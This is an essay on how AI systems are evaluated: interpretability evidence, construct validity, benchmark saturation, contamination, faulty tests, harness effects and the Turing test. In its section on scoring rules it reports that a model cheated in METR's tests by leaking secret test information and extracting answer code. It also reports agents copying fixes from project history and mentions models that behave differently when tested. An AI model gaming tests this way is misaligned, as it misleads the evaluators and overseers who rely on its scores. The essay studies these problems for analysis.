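# Behavioural and mechanistic evaluation of AI systems, and the crisis of evaluation

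## Two kinds of evidence about what an AI system can do

Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how far people can rely on it. Evaluators can use two kinds of evidence. They can give the system a task and watch what it does, or examine the computation inside it while it works. Most evidence so far is of the first kind.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly continued with "Austin". An evaluator with an answer key would record one point. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model had first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or had memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training data. Marking the answer cannot settle this, because both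 routes lead to "Austin".

### What there is to look at inside

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nobody writes the rules it uses. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model learns its own strategies for solving problems as developers train it on large amounts of data. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations the model performs for every word it writes, and developers do not understand most of them.

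The outline of the computation is simple enough. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the word "is" in the Dallas prompt can come to carry something about Dallas. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to what was already there. If *h* is the list at one position, then roughly:

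new *h* = old *h* + (what attention adds) + (what the perceptron adds)

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token *i* is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

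The numbers a model computes while processing an input are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Looking inside a model means recording its activations as it processes an input, or overwriting some of them to see how the output changes. Anyone who has the weights can do both. Interpreting the activations is much harder, because a single artificial neuron typically takes part in many unrelated functions.

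To get round this, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, which approximately reproduces the original model's activations using more interpretable parts called features. For the Dallas prompt, they found a group of features that represent Texas. When they suppressed these in the original model and activated the California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, its answer changed to "Sacramento". An intermediate Texas step therefore did contribute to the original answer. But they also found the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both routes. This case is one of their successes. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

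### Counting, experimenting and looking inside

Behavioural evaluation judges a system only by its inputs and what it says or does in response. The most common form is outcome scoring, which counts successes on a set of tasks. Evaluators compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred multiple-choice chemistry questions with an answer key.

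In the second form, the behavioural experiment, the evaluator varies the conditions to find out how a result came about. In the false-belief test from developmental psychology, for example, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and someone moves it to the green one while he is out. The correct answer to where he will look is blue, because he does not know about the move. An evaluator who only scores outcomes gives a model many such stories and reports the share of correct answers. An experimenter might change the story itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the cupboards transparent doors, so that Maxi can see the chocolate and the correct answer becomes green. If the model still answers "blue", it was probably following the familiar pattern of the story.

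These two are used to answer different questions, but they are easy to mistake for each other because neither involves looking inside the system. Much confusion comes from treating an objection to scoring as an objection to behavioural evidence in general.

Mechanistic evaluation judges a system by measuring its internal computation and intervening on it. Replacing Texas with California was an intervention of this kind. Mechanistic evaluators and behavioural experimenters both want to know how a result came about, though they use different methods. In this respect, the experimenters are closer to mechanistic evaluators than to scorers.

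The definition of "the system" also matters. Today's models often work as agents, taking actions, observing the effects and adjusting. During a test, software called the harness supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and time limits. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may have an ability with a harness that it lacks without one. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. A behavioural evaluator can test the model and harness together. Activations exist only in the model, so a mechanistic evaluator who reads them examines only part of the system that passed the test.

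### What a score is supposed to measure

We can report that a model answered 400 of 500 chemistry questions correctly without any theory, but we need one to conclude from that score that the model understands chemistry.

Psychologists faced this problem with tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used "construct" for a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to justify claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. So the tester collects more evidence and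 judges the claim by the whole pattern. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which counts against ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl distinguish this from predictive validity, where the tester cares only about some later outcome. An employer may use a test with wooden blocks to choose workers without caring about blocks, so long as the scores predict something he does care about. The buyer of an AI system is often in the same position, but a researcher who writes that a model "reasons" needs to know what the test measures.

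In linguistics, Chomsky (1965) introduced another distinction, between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so poor motor control may well explain the dropping. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim American Sign Language instead, and he still did not acquire its syntax.

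Performance can overstate or understate ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of two students, one who lacks the knowledge but passes by cheating, and one who has it but fails from anxiety. They observe that researchers studying language models use this distinction between performance and ability almost exclusively to cast doubt on successes. Researchers tend to treat a failure as a simple lack of ability, which is a double standard, since experimental psychologists apply the distinction to both successes and failures in people.

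The anxious student suffers from what evaluators call an auxiliary factor, something other than the tested ability that affects the result. For a model it may be the format of the question. Van Duijn and colleagues mention base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Such a model may be unable to reply in the form that a false-belief test requires and yet give the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. Evaluators who only read its replies would miss this. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites experimental work to the same effect: prompting a model for an answer is not equivalent to measuring its probabilities directly. (The probabilities are still output, so measuring them remains a behavioural method, although an ordinary chat window does not show them.)

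Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data, is the counterpart of the student's cheating. A model whose training data included Maxi's story and its answer can repeat the answer.

In *Just aware enough*, a paper on awareness in artificial systems, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) give a practical reason to describe abilities instead of reporting only tasks. A swarm of firefighting drones and a neural network for medical images have no task in common, so an evaluator can compare them only by their abilities. Meertens and colleagues define an ability as a "multi-track" disposition to succeed, one that shows in many different circumstances. They also require that an evaluation predict performance on tasks, which ties claims about abilities to something others can check.

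### Three levels of evidence

In their graduate text on language models that act as agents, Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about machine cognition into three levels. They illustrate all three with the false-belief task about Maxi's chocolate.

At the behavioural level, the researcher scores the system's answers. This works with any system, open or closed, and allows a comparison with human scores. Its weakness is that the answer "blue" may come from keeping track of Maxi's belief, from memory, or from some surface cue in the wording. Varying the story narrows the possibilities, but the evidence is still indirect.

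At the representational level, researchers study what the activations encode. For example, they may test whether they can recover from the activations where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is available in the model, but the model may not use it.

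The mechanistic level deals with use. The researcher changes the encoded belief from blue to green and checks whether the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. If it does, the representation is likely to be part of what causes the answer. (Van Duijn and colleagues keep the word "mechanistic" for this third level. Mechanistic evaluation in the sense defined earlier takes in the second as well, since reading activations is already a measurement of the internal computation.)

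Researchers have evidence at every level in at least one case. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on sequences of Othello moves, and it learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a board. The researchers then used probes to recover the full state of the board from the model's activations. When they edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one. Their probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board state themselves. Nanda and colleagues removed that doubt in the same year by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which allowed simpler, linear probes to recover the board.

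Othello is a narrow world with exact rules, and the evidence quickly becomes sparse beyond such cases. Van Duijn and colleagues review capacities from linguistic understanding to self-knowledge and find that behavioural evidence dominates for all of them. For agents, they find that the other two levels of evidence are mostly absent. One reason is that research at those levels requires access to a model's weights, which confines most of it to small models and narrow tasks.

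### Turing's replacement, and what it left open

The behavioural approach to machine intelligence is usually traced to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Van Duijn and colleagues, citing work from 2025, write that current language models can pass the Turing test, so the argument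 over what a pass would mean is no longer hypothetical.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, reads Turing's proposal as a commitment about what counts as evidence. If behaviour is sufficient evidence, then a system that reasons its way to an answer and one that looks it up in a memorised table should be judged the same way. Konigsberg objects that researchers still claim that systems reason or understand, which are claims about process, when their evidence shows only that the output is correct.

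This seems right as an account of the game, but it fits the rest of Turing's paper less well. Turing likened the game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample dialogue, the examiner presses the writer of a sonnet on why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", which is a small behavioural experiment to find out how the poem came about. Turing also saw that such questioning has limits. He had set up a short program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict its response to untried numbers. He also granted that a machine might do something that should count as thinking and still lose the game, because it thinks so differently from a person. He called this objection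 very strong, but set it aside on the ground that it would not matter if some machine did play well.

Evaluators still disagree about much of what this evidence shows. They disagree about whether one correct answer, or even ten thousand in a row, reveals anything about the method behind it. They also disagree about what examining the activations adds if careful variation of the questions can rule out memory and surface cues. When a model passes an examination written for doctors or lawyers, it is unclear whether the pass means the same thing as it does for a person, and whether it predicts how the model will do at the work itself. Internal evidence raises doubts too, because a reading of activations is also a measurement, and anyone who relies on it has to show that it measures what they say it measures. Another open question is whether looking inside a system has ever led evaluators to a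 verdict that they would not have reached from its behaviour.

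## What is meant by a crisis of evaluation

Researchers complained about benchmarks well before they settled on the word "crisis". In July 2024 Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, that benchmarks were "pretty fundamentally broken". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton wrote to the same reporters that many benchmarks are low quality, and that a popular one is hard to give up because people want to compare each new model with the last. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, a blog post that discusses research from that year, already mentions a "benchmark crisis". In February 2025 TheSequence's newsletter essay *What's Wrong With AI Benchmarks* claimed that the field "faces a major crisis". The same month *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed the criticisms for the European Commission's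 research centre.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is often quoted on this subject, but others had made the complaint slightly earlier in nearly the same words. TBPN Digest (2025) summarised his remarks on 3 March 2025 under the heading "Foundation model evaluation in crisis".

People use the term for at least six different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

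### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score near its ceiling and the scores no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) defined a numerical measure of saturation and calculated it for 60 text benchmarks. The paper is part of the work of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation.

They take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard and ask whether the gap between the first and the fifth is large compared with the noise. For a score *s* on a test of *n* questions, they estimate the noise as

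SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / √*n* )

The textbook formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. They then combine the noise in the two scores, divide the gap by it to get a ratio *R*, and define

SE of the gap = √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth best scores 86 per cent. The noise in the gap is about 0.097, so *R* is about 0.41 and the index is about 0.84. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

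That count depends heavily on how the index is calculated. If we divide by *n* in the example, as in the textbook, the index drops from 0.84 to 0.02 and the leaderboard moves from "high" to "low" saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole set, only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. But the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), so it is safer to rely on their ranking than on the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

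The index also depends only on how tightly the top scores cluster, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models all stuck at 30 per cent would produce a high value even though the task remains unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5 per cent are saturated, against 42.9 per cent of those under two. The difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. The other was size, with larger tests saturating less. Some of the effect of size must come from the formula, since a larger *n* lowers the index for any given gap. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private,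 so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

Saturation can be good news, because models that reach the top of a valid test have mastered the task. A test that has become too blunt to rank the leading models can still serve as a coarse filter, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Leading models now reach the ceiling quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9 per cent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

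### Contaminated and faulty tests

Saturation does not show how the models got their high scores. Some models' training data may have included the questions. Developers seldom publish that data, so outsiders can rarely search it for test questions and have to look for signs of them in the scores. They can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them, or compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. The second method raised suspicions about GPT-4's results on programming problems from the site Codeforces.

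Both methods have weaknesses. A model may do worse on the new questions because they are harder, or better on the old ones because its developers tuned it to that style of question, even if it never saw the answers. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* cites 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues showing that models had overfitted to GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, but "overfitted" can mean either that a model had seen the answers or that it was tuned to the style of question. A result that shows no sign of contamination doesn't rule it out, because the training data may also contain a reworded copy of the new question.

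A test can also be flawed itself, and the best-documented cases are in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and automatic tests then show whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after human reviewers had checked the tasks. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and advised others to stop using it.

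According to Useful Machines' summary of the audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. It found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model might fail a task it had solved correctly. The tasks also came from public code that developers use to train models, so a model might pass by recalling a solution from memory.

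OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faults are likely to be more common among those, so the 59 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number 82, or about 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months, and an observer could easily have mistaken that slowdown for a limit of the models.

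OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also adopted it, for the public dashboard described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within months OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Pro too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its endorsement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks came from real projects and were often too strict, too vague or misleading for a model.

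Another problem with SWE-bench Pro was that the project's history may contain the fix the task asks for, and an agent can look it up during the test. In June 2026 researchers at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used an agent to review test runs by Claude Opus 4.8. They reported that in 63 per cent of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web. When they sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. These figures are reported second-hand by Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, and Cursor has its own models to promote, so they call for some caution. But The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding models copying in this way.

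The two figures from Cursor don't measure the same thing. If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it looked up the answer, its score would have fallen to about 32 per cent, but it fell by only 14 points. So either the model could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer, or it remembered the fixes from training, which sealing the test would not prevent. Hyrax cites an estimate from OpenAI that faulty tasks put the test's ceiling at roughly 70 per cent, yet Opus 4.8 scored above that even in the sealed version. Presumably a capable model can still pass many of the "broken" tasks through luck, memory or good guesses about what the tests check for.

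### Tests of something else

A test with fresh, correct questions may still measure the wrong thing, which is the old problem of construct validity. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for this problem and concluded that very few offer a rigorous evaluation. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the research, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), calls for clearer definitions and stronger scientific standards.

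A review of this kind can show that a benchmark's designers gave little reason to treat its score as a measure of, say, reasoning, but showing that the score doesn't measure reasoning requires examining the test itself. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines five of the most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

One of the five tests is GPQA Diamond, a set of questions that are hard even for experts, of which 47 per cent are chemistry, 43 per cent physics and 10 per cent biology. Its designers wanted it for experiments on how people could supervise an AI whose answers they struggle to check, not for measuring reasoning in general. All five tests distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, another of the five, use questions that a web search would not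 answer, to try to make models reason. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. The objection seems right, since a model that met an obscure fact in training can supply it without reasoning.

### One model, two harnesses

The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize ran the model in a different harness for each score. The reasoning effort also differed, but that does not explain the gap, because with effort at the maximum in both harnesses the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

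In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when a game runs long. The choice of harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one.

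OpenAI had already noticed the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every action and gradually lost track of its early moves.

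OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its products use. A person playing the game remembers what she was thinking one move ago, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that the human players didn't have. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. When each company uses its own harness, the scores no longer compare the models alone. ARC Prize now reports both results.

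Readers have to keep scores from different harnesses apart, and many did not. A comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely. TNW repeated it in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same harness.

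### One set of runs, three results

An evaluator chooses the harness before the test. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the non-profit research group METR (2026) also had to choose what to count as a success.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time people would need for tasks the AI completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs. To find the horizon, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

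GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's evaluation, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The evaluation's result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

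| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The choice of rule changes the model's rank as well as its score. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

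Counting a cheat as a failure shows how much the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that took the short cut might have solved the task honestly if the short cut had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model for getting past the scorer, which is a real and worrying ability but a different one from being able to do 270 hours' worth of software work. Leaving the attempts out works only if the remaining tasks resemble the missing ones. Here they did not, and METR was left with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

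METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. More long tasks would narrow the intervals, and a better-sealed environment would remove some of the shortcuts. METR also suspects that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat. But as long as models cheat on some attempts, an evaluator has to decide what the score is for before deciding how to count those attempts.

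### Who chooses the scores

The public learns about most benchmark results from the companies that sell the models. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

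Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to evaluate programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it called it a coding test. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label for the test from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. Published criticism had little visible effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after that report.

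Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". They have good evidence that developers report benchmarks inconsistently, but weaker evidence that developers select them deliberately, because proving that would require the scores that developers left out. Some of the variety also arises because the 139 releases include models for images, audio and video, which need different tests. Still, a developer has an obvious motive to show its best figure, and the introduction to OpenAI's launch text for Astra gave the higher of the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

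Outside evaluators are not fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about the test. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and made no changes to its conclusions, but it still warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### Is this ordinary wear?

One reply to all this is that tests wear out and people replace them. Examiners do not reuse last year's paper, and nobody calls that a crisis. ARC Prize designed its series on this principle and is already considering what should follow ARC-AGI-3. Worn-out tests also seem to disappear from use. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) compares benchmarks that researchers widely regard as saturated with a group still in active use, and finds that the saturated ones appear less often in recent reports on leading models.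 (The comparison is partly circular, since its second group consists of benchmarks that remain in those reports.)

Evaluators can also pool their evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and such an index can keep ranking models consistently as individual tests are introduced and retired. METR did something similar informally when it fell back on other scores and the long-term trend.

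This is a fair answer to saturation, and it partly answers contamination and faulty questions. Its weakness is how quickly benchmarks become unreliable. SWE-bench Pro was the recommended successor for only months before OpenAI withdrew its support, and others had adopted it by then. Pooling helps when tests err in different directions, but it can't remove a bias that they share. By Baack and colleagues' classification, ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks test mathematics, at least in part. An index built from them could rank models in a perfectly stable order, which would show that the tests agree with one another, but still reveal little about how well the models would do the work of a nurse or a solicitor.

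### What better tests can repair

Most of these failures have known remedies, even if people are slow to apply them. Larger and harder tests can separate the leading models again, new questions reduce contamination, and audits find faulty items. Evaluators can publish results for more than one harness and scoring rule, as ARC Prize and METR did, and developers could agree to report a common set of tests.

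An evaluator could remove every fault described so far and still need a separate argument to conclude from a model's score that it "reasons". A better test may even make people more willing to skip that argument. Clean questions also don't remove complications such as evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

ARC-AGI-3 shows the gap even though it is a good test. Its designers used unfamiliar games, tried them on about 500 members of the public and measured how efficiently each player learned. Astra, using the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said in the same post that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, meaning a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed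 rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world outside them.

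## The case for judging systems by their behaviour

A hospital that buys a system to sort incoming patients needs to know how often it will send someone to the wrong queue, and a regulator who has to approve the system needs to know much the same. A description of the system's activations would interest them only if it helped to predict what the system will do. People who want evaluators to judge AI systems by their behaviour start from needs like these, but they disagree about how to do it. Some hold that outcomes are what matter, and that a good enough record of success settles what a system can do. Others think scores are much too crude and want better experiments.

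### Judging by results

In *Turing's Brainchild*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett supports judging systems by their behaviour and defends Turing's imitation game. He argues that thinking, whatever it is, should have effects in the world that we can observe. Critics often call the game behaviouristic, as if Turing had denied that anything goes on inside a thinker, but Dennett says it is "better seen as just scientific". He compares the game to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious to everyone whether the ball went in, when that would otherwise be a delicate judgement.

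*Turing Tests*, a mailing-list post (Firschein, 1986), quotes a 1985 chapter in which Dennett described the Turing test as a "conversation-stopper", not a research tool for psychologists. It was meant to be so hard that even the sternest sceptic would accept a pass. The interrogator may ask about anything, so a question about cheese would expose a program with tricks only for chess and the weather. Dennett concluded that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", but complained that weakened versions were everywhere.

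French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that an interrogator could ask "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the network of associations people build up over a lifetime, and that these would expose any computer that had not experienced the world as humans do. He argued that such questions could even reveal physical differences between the candidates. If French is right, someone who sees only typed answers can learn a great deal about what produced them.

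But GPT-4.5 has since often passed as human without having lived a human life. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a Turing test in March 2025 judges took it for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Either French underestimated how much human experience a model can pick up from text, or the judges questioned it less rigorously than he had in mind, in which case the test did not meet Dennett's condition that it be "well used".

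### Three tiers of performance

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the boldest recent version of the outcome argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*. The four, who work at UC San Diego in fields from philosophy to machine learning, conclude that current language models already have general intelligence.

By Johnson's account, they define intelligence by breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They also reject some requirements that people tend to add. A generally intelligent system can make mistakes and be bad at some tasks, because this is true of every person. It does not have to work like a human brain or surpass people.

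Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that frontier models have reached the first two. A model that falls short of the third is in the same position as almost all humans.

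The argument rests on judging machines as we judge people. We accept that a colleague can do algebra after watching her solve a few problems and hearing her explain them, without examining her neurons. Chen and colleagues answer objections with the same comparison. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories and biases, and we still call them intelligent. To the objection that models lack bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Bergen, one of the four co-authors, readily admits that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, but the four do not take that as a reason to deny that the models are intelligent.

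Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, a paper they revised after the essay appeared, draw the opposite conclusion from Bergen's admission. They also point out that a series of tiers is only as valid as the tests in it. They argue that a score mixes a system's abilities with what its training happened to cover. A benchmark gives the same low mark for ignorance as for inability, whereas we don't think an adult unintelligent because she can't answer questions on a subject she has never studied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise denies that benchmark success alone entails general intelligence.

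The comparison with people is also weakened by how much we already know about them. We can infer a lot from watching a colleague solve a few algebra problems, because we have known many people and know roughly which abilities go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to break these patterns, with superhuman abilities in some domains and subhuman ones in others. We could then infer less from the same few successes about how an AI system would do on untested tasks.

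This does not refute Chen and colleagues, who can point to many abilities already observed and deny that general intelligence means being good at everything. It is a bigger problem for the hospital, which needs to know how a system will behave with future patients.

### One result, two strategies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to study AI agents the way behavioural scientists study people and animals. They begin with two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and finding common ground, the other by making threats. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, meaning that different routes lead to the same end. An evaluator who looked only at the discounts would rate the two negotiators equally, though a client might well prefer to hire only one of them.

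They put the point formally. Let π be an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. Let *M*(π) be its score and φ(π) some property the evaluator cares about, such as its strategy or its robustness. Suppose two agents A and B exist for which

*M*(π_A) = *M*(π_B), but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

Then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a second measure *T*, which the evaluator works out from the agent's sequence of actions and chooses so that

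if φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then *T*(π_A) ≠ *T*(π_B)

(Cherep and colleagues write *B* for this measure.) Two agents with the same *T* must therefore share the property, so *T* determines the property where the score did not. The definition sets a standard for a good test but provides no method for finding one. Two agents may act identically in every situation the evaluator has tried but differently in a new one.

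Sometimes observation is enough. Suppose two agents change a program so that it passes its tests, one by writing in the expected answers for the failing cases and the other by correcting the underlying fault. The evaluator can see the difference by reading the edits.

In other cases the evaluator has to change the test conditions. Suppose one shopping agent recommends whatever has the highest rating, and another works out what the customer wants. If the customer buys in both cases, the sales figures are the same. The evaluator can alter the ratings while keeping the customer's preferences fixed, and see which agent's recommendations change. With customer-service agents, she can vary the difficulty of the complaint. An agent that offers a refund every time is probably following a script, even if all its customers say they are satisfied.

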